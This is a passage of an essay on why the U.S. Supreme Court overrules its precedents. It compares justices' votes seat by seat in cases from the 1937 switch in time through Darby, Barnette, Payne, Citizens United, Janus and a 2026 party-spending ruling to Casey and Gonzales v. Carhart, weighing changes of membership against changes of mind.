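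Cushman argues that justices often felt bound by law they disliked. As a congressman, for example, Mahlon Pitney voted for an 1898 law that banned contracts barring railroad workers from joining unions. The Court struck down the ban in 1908. In 1915 Pitney, by then a justice, wrote the opinion striking down a similar Kansas law because he could not distinguish it from the 1908 case. Stone and Brandeis disapproved of Roosevelt's first farm program but voted to uphold it. Cushman does not dismiss politics, and his list of causes includes the Depression, a wave of strikes, and appointments that followed from presidential elections.

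Such examples make it risky to infer a justice's politics from a vote. They don't show why Roberts voted differently in 1937 than in 1936. A wider sample of his votes is more useful for that than two famous cases.

### Measuring Roberts's votes

Ho and Quinn collected every divided decision from February 1932, when Cardozo was confirmed, to June 1941, a total of 334 cases and 2,813 votes by fourteen justices. In the simplest part of their analysis, they count how often Roberts voted with all three liberals (Brandeis, Cardozo and Stone) or with all four conservatives (Willis Van Devanter, James McReynolds, Sutherland and Butler). Each term starts in October and is named for the year in which it starts, so *Parrish* belongs to the 1936 term.

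| Term | Divided cases | With all three liberals | With all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from February 1932) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

The jump in 1936 was the first change from one term to the next that was large enough to rule out chance. These figures suggest that Roberts had drifted toward the conservatives and then abruptly returned to where he started, rather than that he was a lifelong conservative who gave way. However, the estimate of where he started rests on only twelve cases.

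Agreement rates can also change because the cases change. To allow for this, Ho and Quinn placed the justices along a line according to how often they voted together, and estimated two numbers for each case. In simplified form, the probability that a justice votes with the majority is

Φ(*a* + *bx*)

where *x* is the justice's position on the line and Φ is the standard function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number *a* reflects how one-sided the vote was. The number *b* reflects how closely the division followed the line. In *Snyder v. Massachusetts*, a murder case in which liberals and conservatives voted together on both sides, *b* is close to zero and the case hardly affects anyone's estimated position. *Nebbia* divided the Court along the usual lines and counts for much more. The researchers did not have to label any outcome liberal or conservative. They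 only assumed that Brandeis and Butler were on opposite sides.

They then estimated two positions for Roberts, one for the 131 divided cases before *Parrish* and one for the 21 from that day to the end of the term. The first was between those of Hughes and Van Devanter. The second was statistically indistinguishable from that of Brandeis, and there was practically no chance, under the model, that Roberts had stayed in the same place or moved to the right. To find out when he moved, they repeated the calculation with each of 61 earlier cases as the dividing point. The sharpest change came near the start of the 1936 term, soon after the election and before anyone outside the administration knew of the court-packing plan. When they left out the 1936 term, no leftward move appeared, which is evidence against a gradual shift.

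This is strong evidence that Roberts's voting changed suddenly, but Ho and Quinn do not claim that it shows why. Their model can account for a change in the cases that affected all the justices, but not one that mattered only to Roberts, such as better-drafted laws that met his particular objections. They point out that an internalist who offers this explanation must also explain why Roberts soon moved back to the right. The timing of the change best fits the election, but it is based on the dates when the Court announced its decisions, and the justices had voted earlier.

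Roberts's move back is harder to measure because five new justices arrived between 1937 and 1940, leaving the model few fixed points for comparing him before and after. But within three terms he was the most conservative member of the Court. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term transformation overwhelmingly to Roosevelt's appointees.

### What the new majority overruled

The Senate killed Roosevelt's plan in July 1937, but by then he had begun to get the openings it was meant to create. Van Devanter retired that June, and Black took his seat. Stanley Reed, Frankfurter, William O. Douglas and Frank Murphy followed by early 1940, which gave Roosevelt's appointees a majority.

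In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court upheld a federal law that set minimum wages and maximum hours for men and women who made goods for sale across state lines. The main precedent against the law was *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, a 5–4 decision of 1918 that had stopped Congress from banning the interstate shipment of goods made with child labor. Writing for a unanimous Court, Stone overruled *Hammer* because it had departed from the decisions before and after it. He could rely on *Parrish* to uphold the minimum wage.

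None of the justices who decided *Hammer* took part in *Darby*. The last of them, McReynolds, had retired three days earlier. As with *Wilko*, the overruling therefore counts as replacement by default. Comparing *Darby* with *Jones & Laughlin* is more informative. Three of the five justices in the *Jones & Laughlin* majority were still sitting in 1941, and Frankfurter and Douglas had replaced the other two. All five voted to uphold the law in *Darby*. Black, Reed and Murphy had replaced three of the four dissenters, and McReynolds's seat was empty. The appointments thus turned a 5–4 vote into an 8–0 one. They may not have been necessary for the result, since five justices had already voted for broad federal power in 1937, but if the four dissenters had still been sitting, the outcome would again have depended on Roberts.

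Published votes can also hide disagreement. *The Hughes Court Docket Books*, which examines the justices' private records for the 1937 to 1940 terms, finds many cases in which a justice voted one way in conference and another in the final decision. A unanimous decision may therefore include justices who had doubts and chose not to publish them.

The appointments were decisive in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944). Democratic Party election officials had refused Lonnie Smith, a Black dentist in Houston, a ballot in the party's 1940 primary because of his race. The winner of the Democratic primary in Texas then almost always won the general election. In *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935), the Court had unanimously allowed the party to exclude Black voters, reasoning that it was a private organization and the Constitution restrained only the state. The Court overruled *Grovey* 8–1 in *Smith*.

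Seven of the nine justices in 1944 were Roosevelt appointees who had joined the Court since *Grovey*. All seven voted to overrule it, so the new justices alone supplied more than the five votes needed. Stone and Roberts sat in both cases, and only Stone changed his vote. If the other justices from *Grovey* had remained and voted as before, the decision would have stood 8–1.

Roberts, who had written *Grovey*, was the only dissenter. He declined to defend its reasoning but objected to the speed of the reversal. Overruling a decision after nine years, he wrote, tended to put the Court's rulings in the same class as "a restricted railroad ticket, good for this day and train only". He warned that later justices might soon repudiate the new decision too. Roberts's own vote had overturned *Adkins* ten months after the Court reaffirmed it, although by his own account he had never endorsed *Adkins*.

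The majority had a legal argument as well as the votes. In *United States v. Classic* (1941), the Court had held that a primary could be an integral part of choosing members of Congress, which weakened the idea that it was the party's private business. Roberts had joined that decision, and *Smith v. Allwright 321 U.S. 649 (1944)*, an encyclopedia entry, reports contemporary accounts that some of the other justices thought he had been "duped" into it. But the new justices had helped to decide *Classic* too, so, as with *Agostini*, the change in law is hard to separate from the change in membership. Roberts's prediction of another quick reversal proved wrong in this case, and no later Court has reinstated *Grovey*.

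### The flag salute cases

Roosevelt's appointees also reversed one of their own decisions. *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940) concerned two Jehovah's Witness children whom a Pennsylvania school had expelled for refusing, on religious grounds, to salute the flag. Frankfurter wrote for an 8–1 majority, over Stone's dissent, that school authorities could require the salute. West Virginia then made the salute compulsory statewide, in a resolution that borrowed heavily from Frankfurter's opinion. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court overruled *Gobitis* and held 6–3 that schools could not force any child to salute.

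The table gives each justice's vote on whether schools could require the salute.

| Justice in 1940 | Vote | Justice in 1943 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes (chief justice) | Yes | Jackson | No |
| McReynolds | Yes | Rutledge | No |
| Stone | No | Stone (now chief justice) | No |
| Roberts | Yes | Roberts | Yes |
| Black | Yes | Black | No |
| Reed | Yes | Reed | Yes |
| Frankfurter | Yes | Frankfurter | Yes |
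| Douglas | Yes | Douglas | No |
| Murphy | Yes | Murphy | No |

The rows are organized by justice rather than by seat in one respect. When Hughes retired in 1941, Roosevelt promoted Stone to chief justice and gave Stone's old seat to Robert Jackson. Hughes and McReynolds had left the Court since *Gobitis*, and Jackson and Wiley Rutledge were the two newcomers.

An 8–1 precedent takes four changed votes to overrule. Replacing only Hughes and McReynolds gives 6–3 in favor of the compulsory flag salute. Changing only the votes of Black, Douglas and Murphy gives 5–4, still in favor. Neither change would have been enough by itself, so *Barnette* counts as both replacement and conversion. With all three changed votes, one of the two new justices would have been enough.

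The three justices who changed sides had announced a year earlier, dissenting in *Jones v. Opelika* (1942), a case about taxes on the sale of religious literature, that they now believed *Gobitis* was wrong. Black and Douglas explained in *Barnette* that they had joined the majority in 1940 because they were reluctant to let the Constitution stand in the way of state regulation. Many New Deal lawyers had learned that reluctance from *Adkins*, but on further reflection the two justices concluded that they had misapplied the lesson. The treatment of Jehovah's Witnesses may also have influenced them. In the months around *Gobitis*, mobs attacked Witnesses in hundreds of places, and schools expelled many more of their children.

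The three federal judges who first heard *Barnette* refused to follow *Gobitis*, observing that four of the seven remaining *Gobitis* justices had publicly called the decision unsound. Like the New Jersey court that discounted *Hepburn* in 1870, they correctly predicted the reversal. *Rodriguez de Quijas* later barred lower courts from disregarding a Supreme Court precedent because they expect it to be overruled.

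Roosevelt had chosen his justices mainly for their support of federal and state economic regulation, and that support did not determine their views on religion and speech. His seven appointees divided 5–2 in *Barnette*. They divided more closely over taxes on religious literature, which the Court upheld 5–4 in *Opelika* in June 1942, with James Byrnes in the majority. Byrnes resigned that October, and Rutledge took his place. In May 1943, with the other eight justices voting as they had in *Opelika*, the Court struck down such taxes 5–4 in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania* and set aside its *Opelika* judgment.

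## Criminal procedure, state employment, campaign spending and union fees since 1961

Roosevelt's appointees had mostly overruled precedents that stood in the way of economic regulation and civil rights. Since 1961 reversals have gone in both political directions. Under Earl Warren, chief justice from 1953 to 1969, the Court overruled several precedents to give criminal defendants more rights. Republican presidents made all ten appointments between 1969 and 1991. Since 1969 new justices have more often overruled precedents that liberals valued, though in 1985 one of Richard Nixon's appointees helped restore a liberal one.

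### Two Warren Court reversals

In *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949), the Court held 6–3 that state prosecutors could use evidence that police had seized illegally. The Court overruled *Wolf* in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). Cleveland police had forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house without producing a valid warrant and found obscene books. Ohio convicted her of possessing them. Six justices voted to reverse the conviction, but one of them, Potter Stewart, relied on freedom of speech and took no position on *Wolf*.

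That left exactly five votes to overrule. Douglas had dissented in *Wolf*, and Tom Clark and William Brennan, who now held the seats of the other two dissenters, agreed with him. The reversal also needed the votes of Warren, whose predecessor had voted with the *Wolf* majority, and Black, who had voted with that majority himself but changed his mind.

*Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) was less divisive. Florida had tried Clarence Gideon for breaking into a pool hall and refused him a lawyer, which *Betts v. Brady* (1942) allowed in most cases. All nine justices voted to overrule *Betts*. None of the six justices in the *Betts* majority was still on the Court, so the vote comparison counts *Gideon* as replacement by default. But the decision had broad support. The justices appointed since *Betts* came from both parties, and one of them, John Marshall Harlan, had dissented in *Mapp*. Twenty-two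 states also asked the Court to overrule *Betts*, though the new rule would cost them money.

### Minimum wages for state employees

The Court reversed itself twice in seventeen years on whether Congress could set wages and hours for state employees. In *Maryland v. Wirtz* (1968), it upheld a federal law that set them for workers at state schools and hospitals. In *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), it overruled *Wirtz* and protected the states' "traditional governmental functions" from such laws. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), it overruled *Usery*. The table gives the vote in each case on whether Congress had this power.

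| Seat | *Wirtz* (1968) | *Usery* (1976) | *Garcia* (1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, then Burger | Yes | No | No |
| Black, then Powell | Yes | No | No |
| Harlan, then Rehnquist | Yes | No | No |
| Fortas, then Blackmun | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brennan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marshall | – | Yes | Yes |
| Stewart, then O'Connor (1981) | No | No | No |
| Douglas, then Stevens | No | Yes | Yes |

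Appointments explain the first reversal, in *Usery*. Nixon named Warren Burger, Harry Blackmun, Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist, and each of them voted against federal power where his predecessor had voted for it. Nobody who voted in both cases changed sides. The second reversal happened because Blackmun changed his position. Sandra Day O'Connor, the only new justice since *Usery*, voted as her predecessor, Stewart, had.

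*Repairing the Irreparable* (Louk, 2016) uses the justices' private papers to reconstruct how Blackmun changed his position. He was assigned to write a majority opinion that would have kept *Usery*, but one of his law clerks insisted that the traditional functions test did not work, and he switched sides only weeks before the opinion was due to appear. The Court heard the case argued again, and Blackmun wrote the opinion that overruled *Usery*.

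The clerk had evidence from the lower courts, which had found that licensing drivers was a traditional function but regulating traffic was not. Nobody could state a principle that separated the two. Louk adds that the test was also awkward for conservatives, who had to argue that a state service belonged to government by nature in order to protect it from Congress, although many of them would have preferred private firms to provide it. Blackmun could not have known in 1976 how hard *Usery* would be to apply. He learned this over the next nine years, which makes *Garcia* one of the better examples of a justice learning from experience.

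In a short dissent, Rehnquist predicted that a majority would return to his view. Later justices protected the states in other ways, for example by forbidding Congress to order state officials to run federal programs, but they left *Garcia* in place.

### Evidence about murder victims

The justices have seldom argued about the Court's membership as openly as they did in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). The case concerned victim impact evidence, which describes a murder victim's character and the effect of the death on the family. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Court had held 5–4 that prosecutors could not present such evidence to a jury choosing between death and prison. Justice Powell reasoned for the majority that a killer usually knows nothing about the victim's family or good qualities, so they have no bearing on blame, and that the evidence might lead a jury to value some victims above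 others.

In *South Carolina v. Gathers* (1989), the Court extended the rule to prosecutors' closing arguments, again by a 5–4 vote. The victim was an unemployed man who called himself a preacher. The prosecutor had read the jury a prayer found among the victim's scattered belongings and pointed out that he carried a voter registration card.

Two years later the Court overruled most of both decisions. A Tennessee jury had convicted Pervis Payne of stabbing Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter to death. Christopher's three-year-old son, Nicholas, survived. At the sentencing hearing, Payne's parents, his girlfriend and a psychologist described him as caring, good with children and unusually polite. When asked how the murders had affected Nicholas, his grandmother said he cried for his mother and sister. The jury sentenced Payne to death. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence 6–3.

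| Seat | *Booth* (1987) | *Gathers* (1989) | *Payne* (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist (chief justice) | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| White | Admit | Exclude | Admit |
| O'Connor | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Scalia | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Powell, then Kennedy | Exclude | Admit | Admit |
| Brennan, then Souter | Exclude | Exclude | Admit |
| Marshall | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Blackmun | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
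| Stevens | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |

The seven justices who sat in both *Booth* and *Payne* each voted the same way in both cases, so the difference in outcome between the two came entirely from changes in membership. Anthony Kennedy's replacement of Powell in 1988 was enough to reverse the 5–4 vote, and David Souter's arrival in 1990 made it 6–3.

By 1989 five sitting justices thought *Booth* was wrong, but it survived in *Gathers* because Byron White followed it anyway. In a two-sentence opinion, White wrote that the Court had to rule for Gathers unless it was going to overrule *Booth*. O'Connor, joined by Rehnquist and Kennedy, stood "ready to overrule it if the Court would do so". Given the votes in *Gathers*, either Souter's appointment or White's return to his earlier position would have been enough to overrule *Booth*. White never explained why he was willing to overrule in 1991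 what he had applied in 1989.

#### Rehnquist's reasons

Rehnquist first argued that *Booth* was wrong because courts had always considered the harm a crime caused when they set the punishment. A defendant facing a death sentence could present almost any evidence in his favor, and Rehnquist thought it unfair to let four witnesses praise Payne while keeping out one answer about Nicholas.

He then explained why precedent should not save the rule. He made the usual point that stare decisis is weakest in constitutional cases, and argued that it matters most for property and contract rights, where reliance is greatest, and much less for rules of procedure and evidence. He also noted that *Booth* and *Gathers* had been decided "by the narrowest of margins, over spirited dissents", that justices had questioned them since, and that lower courts had applied them inconsistently. He counted 33 constitutional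 decisions that the Court had overruled in whole or in part in the previous twenty terms, including both *Wirtz* and *Usery*.

The point about narrow margins was the most far-reaching, because if a close vote weakens a precedent, the losing side has a reason to keep objecting and wait for one retirement. Bradley had said something similar in 1871, when he refused to defer to the bare majority in *Hepburn*.

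#### Marshall's reply

Thurgood Marshall began his dissent, "Power, not reason, is the new currency of this Court's decisionmaking." He wrote that neither the law nor the facts behind *Booth* had changed in four years: "Only the personnel of this Court did." Every argument in Rehnquist's opinion had already appeared in the earlier dissents. Marshall accepted that the Court may overrule a precedent for a special reason, such as later decisions that undermine it, newly discovered facts, or proof that it has made the law incoherent, but he found no such reason here.

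Marshall was right that there was little evidence of confusion in the lower courts. Rehnquist cited O'Connor's 1989 description of one real disagreement, but the Court had settled it in *Gathers* itself. He also cited his own dissent in a different case, in which he had not mentioned inconsistent rulings. His last citation was to a single Ohio case in which the judges had disagreed with each other.

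Souter offered a better practical argument. He imagined a robber who kills a minister in the street while the victim's wife and daughter watch from a parked car. Under *Booth*, the sentencing jury should not consider the family, because the robber did not know they were there. Yet the same jury will already have heard the widow testify about the killing. If the daughter had shouted "Daddy, look out" before the shot, evidence about the family would become admissible. Souter concluded that the rule would achieve its purpose only with a second jury or a much less informative trial. This is a serious objection to *Booth*, but the Court could have considered it in 1987, so it does not show what had changed since then, which was Marshall's question.

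Antonin Scalia denied that this question was important. He had written in *Gathers* that the Court rarely overrules precedent without a change in its personnel. In *Payne* he responded to the charge that the majority was relying on power by arguing that the real rule of power would be to keep a badly reasoned decision only because it "once attracted five votes." He also accused the *Booth* majority of unsettling long practice, since juries had heard victim impact evidence for years before that 1987 decision.

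Marshall also worried about the incentives for lower courts. The Tennessee Supreme Court had called the *Booth* rule an affront to civilized people, then briefly concluded that nobody had violated it. Marshall saw this as open defiance, which the majority had rewarded by quoting the Tennessee opinion with approval. Like the New Jersey court in 1870, the Tennessee judges had correctly guessed how the justices would rule.

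In his *Payne* dissent, Justice Marshall listed seventeen decisions that he thought the majority's reasoning endangered. By 1997 the Court had overruled three of them, on double jeopardy, racial preferences in broadcasting and, in *Agostini*, public school teachers in religious schools. But even a majority with new members left most of the list alone, including *Garcia* and a ban on executing people who are insane. A year after *Payne*, three members of its majority, O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter, invoked stare decisis in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* to keep the core of the right to abortion.

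Marshall announced his retirement on the day of the decision. The Court overruled only part of *Booth*, leaving in place the ban on a victim's relatives telling the jury what sentence they wanted. Oklahoma's courts assumed that this ban had been overruled too, but the Court corrected them in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016), saying that only the justices could overrule it.

### Corporate spending on elections

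In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the Court upheld a 2002 federal ban on corporations and unions using their general funds to pay for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The vote on the ban was 5–4, with O'Connor in the majority. She retired in January 2006, and Samuel Alito took her seat.

The new majority narrowed *McConnell* before overruling part of it. In 2007 the Court held 5–4 that the ban covered only advertisements that a viewer could reasonably understand only as an appeal to vote for or against a candidate. Then Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer a film critical of Hillary Clinton on cable television during the 2008 primaries. After the first argument in its case, the justices asked for a second on whether to overrule *McConnell* and an older decision, *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). In *Citizens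 United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), they overruled *Austin* and the relevant part of *McConnell*, 5–4.

The result changed because Alito, who had replaced O'Connor, voted differently than she had in 2003. The six justices who sat in both cases voted the same way each time. John Roberts, who had replaced Rehnquist, and Sonia Sotomayor, who had replaced Souter, voted as their predecessors had.

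In *Austin* (1990), O'Connor dissented because she thought a state could not restrict corporate election spending, while Rehnquist voted to allow the restriction. By *McConnell* (2003), each had switched sides. If O'Connor had kept her 1990 view, *McConnell* would have come out the other way and Alito's appointment would have made no difference to the vote count. When a new appointment appears to change how a seat votes, the previous justice may have already changed it by changing their mind.

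Kennedy, writing for the majority in 2010, argued that *Austin* had itself departed from earlier decisions protecting corporate speech, and that the government no longer relied on *Austin*'s main reasoning. John Paul Stevens answered in dissent much as Marshall had in 1991, writing that the only relevant change was in the Court's composition. Kennedy's argument has some force, because *Austin* fit poorly with a 1978 ruling on corporate spending in referendums, but that conflict already existed in 2003, when five justices followed *Austin*.

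### A vacancy and the fees of union nonmembers

Two lawsuits over union fees came closest to a natural experiment, in which chance or outside events change one factor while others stay much the same, making a before-and-after comparison informative. The Court considered the same constitutional question twice in just over two years, with the same eight justices and a change in only one seat.

*Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977) allowed a public employer to require workers who had not joined a union to pay a share of the cost of bargaining on their behalf, but not of the union's political activities. Supporters thought this fair because the union had to represent those workers too. Opponents argued that bargaining with a government is itself political, so compulsory fees made people pay for speech they disagreed with. In *Harris v. Quinn* (2014), Alito's opinion for five justices criticized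 *Abood* at length but did not overrule it.

Rebecca Friedrichs, a California teacher, asked the Court to take that step. The justices heard *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association* in January 2016, and their questions suggested that they would overrule *Abood* 5–4. Scalia died in February. In March the Court announced that it had divided equally, so the union's victory in the lower court stood.

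Neil Gorsuch took Scalia's seat in April 2017. Mark Janus, who worked on child support for the state of Illinois, brought the same challenge to a fee of about $45 a month. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court overruled *Abood* 5–4. Gorsuch voted with Roberts, Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Alito, while Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer, Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented.

| | *Friedrichs* (2016) | *Janus* (2018) |
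|---|---|---|
| Eight continuing justices | 4–4 | 4–4 |
| Scalia's seat | Vacant | Gorsuch: overrule |
| Effect on *Abood* | None | Overruled |

The Court does not publish individual votes in a tie, but the same eight justices had divided 4–4 along these lines in *Harris*, so the inference is strong. The federal government also changed sides, supporting the union in *Friedrichs* and then Janus after Donald Trump became president. This apparently did not change any of the eight justices' votes.

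The comparison shows that filling the empty seat with Gorsuch made the difference, but not that he moved the Court from where it had been before the vacancy, since Scalia would probably have supplied the same fifth vote in 2016. A comparison with Merrick Garland, Obama's blocked nominee, is more useful. Nobody knows how Garland would have voted, but another Democratic appointee would probably have joined the four who voted to keep *Abood*. In that sense the Court overruled the precedent because of a death, a Senate majority's decision and an election, although the legal arguments against it had been in print for years.

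The justices in *Janus* also disagreed about reliance on *Abood*. Kagan wrote in dissent that more than twenty states had laws built on the decision, as were thousands of contracts covering millions of workers. Alito answered that unions had been on notice for years that the Court had doubts about it. The justices in the majority had largely given that notice themselves. If criticism from the bench makes later reliance unreasonable, a majority can weaken a precedent by criticizing it before overruling it.

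### Party spending in 2026

In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, decided on June 30, 2026, the Court struck down limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The decision tests the idea that new justices act quickly. Parties could already spend unlimited amounts independently. For coordinated spending, such as an advertisement planned with the campaign, a national committee's limit in 2026 was at most $130,600 for a House candidate and about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate.

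The Court had upheld these limits 5–4 in 2001, in *Colorado II*. Republican committees sued again in 2022, joined by JD Vance, then a Senate candidate. The federal court of appeals in Cincinnati ruled against them, although most of its judges questioned *Colorado II*. *Rodriguez de Quijas* required the court to follow that precedent. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the court explained that "in a hierarchical legal system, we must follow that decision".

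Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion overruled *Colorado II* in hedged terms. He wrote that later decisions had already destroyed its reasoning, so that it was no longer good law, then went through the usual considerations and concluded, "To the extent that *Colorado II* has retained any vitality, it is now overruled." A historian could date the end of the precedent to 2026 or argue that it had been losing force since 2014, though only the 2026 date mattered for the court of appeals.

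#### The dispute about donors

Both sides agreed that the government may stop donors from evading the limit on gifts to a candidate, which is $7,000 for a primary and general election together. They disagreed about whether the party limits were needed for this. Kavanaugh thought three other protections were enough: the $7,000 limit, public disclosure, and a rule that counts money given to a party but directed to a candidate as a gift to the candidate. He also pointed out that most states largely let parties coordinate spending freely and no evidence of corruption had emerged there.

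Kagan replied in dissent with arithmetic. A candidate can form a joint fundraising committee with the national party and its fifty state parties. One donor may then write a single check for

$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300

where the second figure is the limit for the national party and the third covers the states. State parties usually pass their share on to the national party, sometimes the same day. Without the coordination limits, the national party can spend nearly all of it on the candidate's bills. The donor never has to direct the money anywhere, so the rule against directed gifts does not apply. Kavanaugh's answer, that the donor loses control of the money, is true in law but does not fully meet her point that a candidate can ask for the check and know where it will go.

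#### The votes

| Justice in 2001 | Limits valid? | Same seat in 2026 | Limits valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist (chief justice) | No | Roberts (chief justice) | No |
| Stevens | Yes | Kagan | Yes |
| O'Connor | Yes | Alito | No |
| Scalia | No | Gorsuch | No |
| Kennedy | No | Kavanaugh | No |
| Souter | Yes | Sotomayor | Yes |
| Thomas | No | Thomas | No |
| Ginsburg | Yes | Barrett | No |
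| Breyer | Yes | Jackson | Yes |

In seven of the nine seats, the justice voted the same way as the seat's occupant in 2001. Alito and Amy Coney Barrett voted against the limits, which their predecessors had voted to uphold, and either change alone would have been enough for a majority against them. Thomas, the only justice who took part in both cases, did not change his position. *National Republican Senatorial Committee* is therefore another case of pure replacement, but a slow one. Judging by these votes, the Court could have had a majority against the limits from 2006, when Alito arrived, but the precedent lasted twenty more years.

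Kavanaugh attributed the result to legal developments in the meantime. In *McCutcheon* (2014) and *Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), the Court had examined campaign finance limits more strictly and had refused to treat a donor's influence or access as corruption. As in *Agostini*, however, the changes in the law came partly from changes in membership. Alito was in the 5–4 majority in *McCutcheon*, and the six justices in the *Cruz* majority were all Republican appointees.

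Kagan disputed that the law had changed as much as Kavanaugh claimed. She argued that the 2001 Court had used the same basic test and rested its decision on the danger of trading money for official favors, which the current majority still recognized. She noted that Kavanaugh's opinion gave "pride of place" to Thomas's old dissent, and she placed the decision among recent overrulings that she attributed to "a new majority's new outlook". She and Kavanaugh quoted the same sentence from *Payne* praising stare decisis.

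Kavanaugh also relied on a change in the facts. Parties had lost ground to outside groups, which raised over $15.7 billion for the 2024 elections, compared with the parties' $2.7 billion. Kagan found this argument hard to accept from the Court that decided *Citizens United*, since that decision had helped create the groups that now outspend the parties. If she is right, the change Kavanaugh cited as a reason to overrule precedent resulted partly from the Court's earlier overruling in *Citizens United*.

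## Abortion: from Roe to Dobbs, 1973 to 2022

*Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion, lasted forty-nine years, compared with twenty-five for *Colorado II*. Several presidents hoped to appoint justices who would overrule *Roe*. The Court did not do so in 1992, although Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. It overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2022), after Donald Trump had appointed three justices.

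### What *Roe* decided

An 1857 Texas law made abortion a crime unless the woman's life was at stake. In 1970 two lawyers challenged it on behalf of Norma McCorvey, a 21-year-old in her third pregnancy, identified in court papers as Jane Roe. They argued that the constitutional right to privacy, which already covered contraception, also covered abortion. Texas replied that the Constitution protected the life of the fetus. Bernick points out in *Vindicating Cassandra* that each side wanted the Court to declare the other's position unconstitutional.

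Roe won 7–2. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids the states to take away liberty without due process of law, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that this liberty included a woman's decision to end a pregnancy. He divided pregnancy into three stages. During the first three months, a state could not interfere with the decision. After that, it could regulate abortion to protect the woman's health. Once the fetus was viable, meaning able to survive outside the womb, the state could ban abortion except where the woman's life or health required it. At the time, doctors put viability at about 28 weeks. Thirty states had laws against abortion at every stage of pregnancy and could no longer enforce them.

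The justices' votes in Roe did not follow the party of the president who had appointed them. Republican presidents had appointed five of the seven justices in the majority, and a Democratic president had appointed Byron White, one of the two dissenters.

### Why *Casey* kept the core of *Roe*

In the decade before 1992, the federal government asked the Court five times to overrule *Roe*. Blackmun (1992), in his separate opinion in *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pennsylvania v. Casey*, recalled that four justices had "appeared poised" to end the right to abortion in 1989. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, who had both joined *Roe*, then retired, and George H. W. Bush replaced them with David Souter and Clarence Thomas. Opponents of *Roe* seemed to need only one of the two new justices' votes to overrule it.

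The next case, *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pennsylvania v. Casey* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1992), concerned a Pennsylvania law that regulated abortion without banning it. Among other things, a woman had to wait 24 hours after receiving certain information, and a married woman had to state that she had told her husband. The federal government again asked the justices to overrule *Roe*, and Thomas and three others were willing to. But Anthony Kennedy, one of the four whom Blackmun had counted in 1989, wrote a joint opinion with Souter and Sandra Day O'Connor that kept the right to abortion before viability. Blackmun and John Paul Stevens joined them in that holding, which made a majority of five.

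Ronald Reagan had appointed O'Connor and Kennedy, and Bush had appointed Souter. According to *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an encyclopedia entry, the joint opinion hinted that some of its authors might not have joined *Roe* in 1973, and that precedent decided the matter for them. They gave several reasons for following it:

- Courts could apply the viability rule, which set a simple limit on state laws.
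- For two decades people had arranged their relationships and careers on the assumption that abortion would be available if contraception failed.
- Later decisions had not undermined *Roe*.
- Medicine had made viability somewhat earlier, but the rule did not depend on the exact week.

The three justices then compared *Roe* with two lines of precedent that the Court had abandoned. *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* had ended the protection for freedom of contract, and *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) had ended the rule that states could segregate schools by race. In both cases, they argued, the country had come to see the facts differently. They saw no similar change with abortion, so a reversal would rest only on a "present doctrinal disposition to come out differently", which they thought was not enough.

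Their last reason concerned the Court itself. When the Court rules on an intensely divisive question, they wrote, people will try to overturn the ruling, and a reversal without the most convincing justification will look like "a surrender to political pressure". It would also betray those who had accepted the ruling even though doing so was hard for them. A problem with this argument is that the more fiercely people attack a precedent, the more protection it gets. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that public opinion should have no more influence on precedent than on any other question of law.

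*Casey* also departed from precedent more than its reasoning suggests. The joint opinion replaced *Roe*'s trimester framework with a rule that a state may not place an "undue burden" on abortion before viability, and it overruled parts of two decisions from the 1980s. The Court upheld most of Pennsylvania's law but struck down the requirement that a married woman notify her husband before an abortion.

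*Casey* shows that presidents have only imprecise control over doctrine through appointments. White, by then the only justice appointed by a Democrat, voted to overrule *Roe*. But the choice of justice could still matter. Reagan had first nominated Robert Bork, a judge who had openly criticized *Roe*, for Kennedy's seat, and the Senate rejected him in 1987. If Bork had been confirmed, the Court would probably have overruled *Roe* in 1992.

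### Smaller changes between 2000 and 2020

In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the Court struck down Nebraska's ban on a method of late abortion that opponents call partial-birth abortion. The law had no exception for the woman's health, and its wording might also have covered the usual method of second-trimester abortion. Congress then banned the late method nationwide in a more precisely worded law, again without a health exception. The Court upheld that law in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007).

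Both votes were 5–4, and the seven justices who sat in both cases did not change sides. The outcome changed because O'Connor had voted to strike down the Nebraska ban and her successor, Samuel Alito, voted to uphold the federal one. Kennedy's majority opinion distinguished *Stenberg* and did not overrule it. But the decision weakened *Casey*, because the Court accepted new reasons for restricting abortion that were unrelated to fetal viability, such as protecting the integrity of the medical profession. Chief Justice John Roberts later cited this in *Dobbs* as evidence that the law had moved away from the viability rule.

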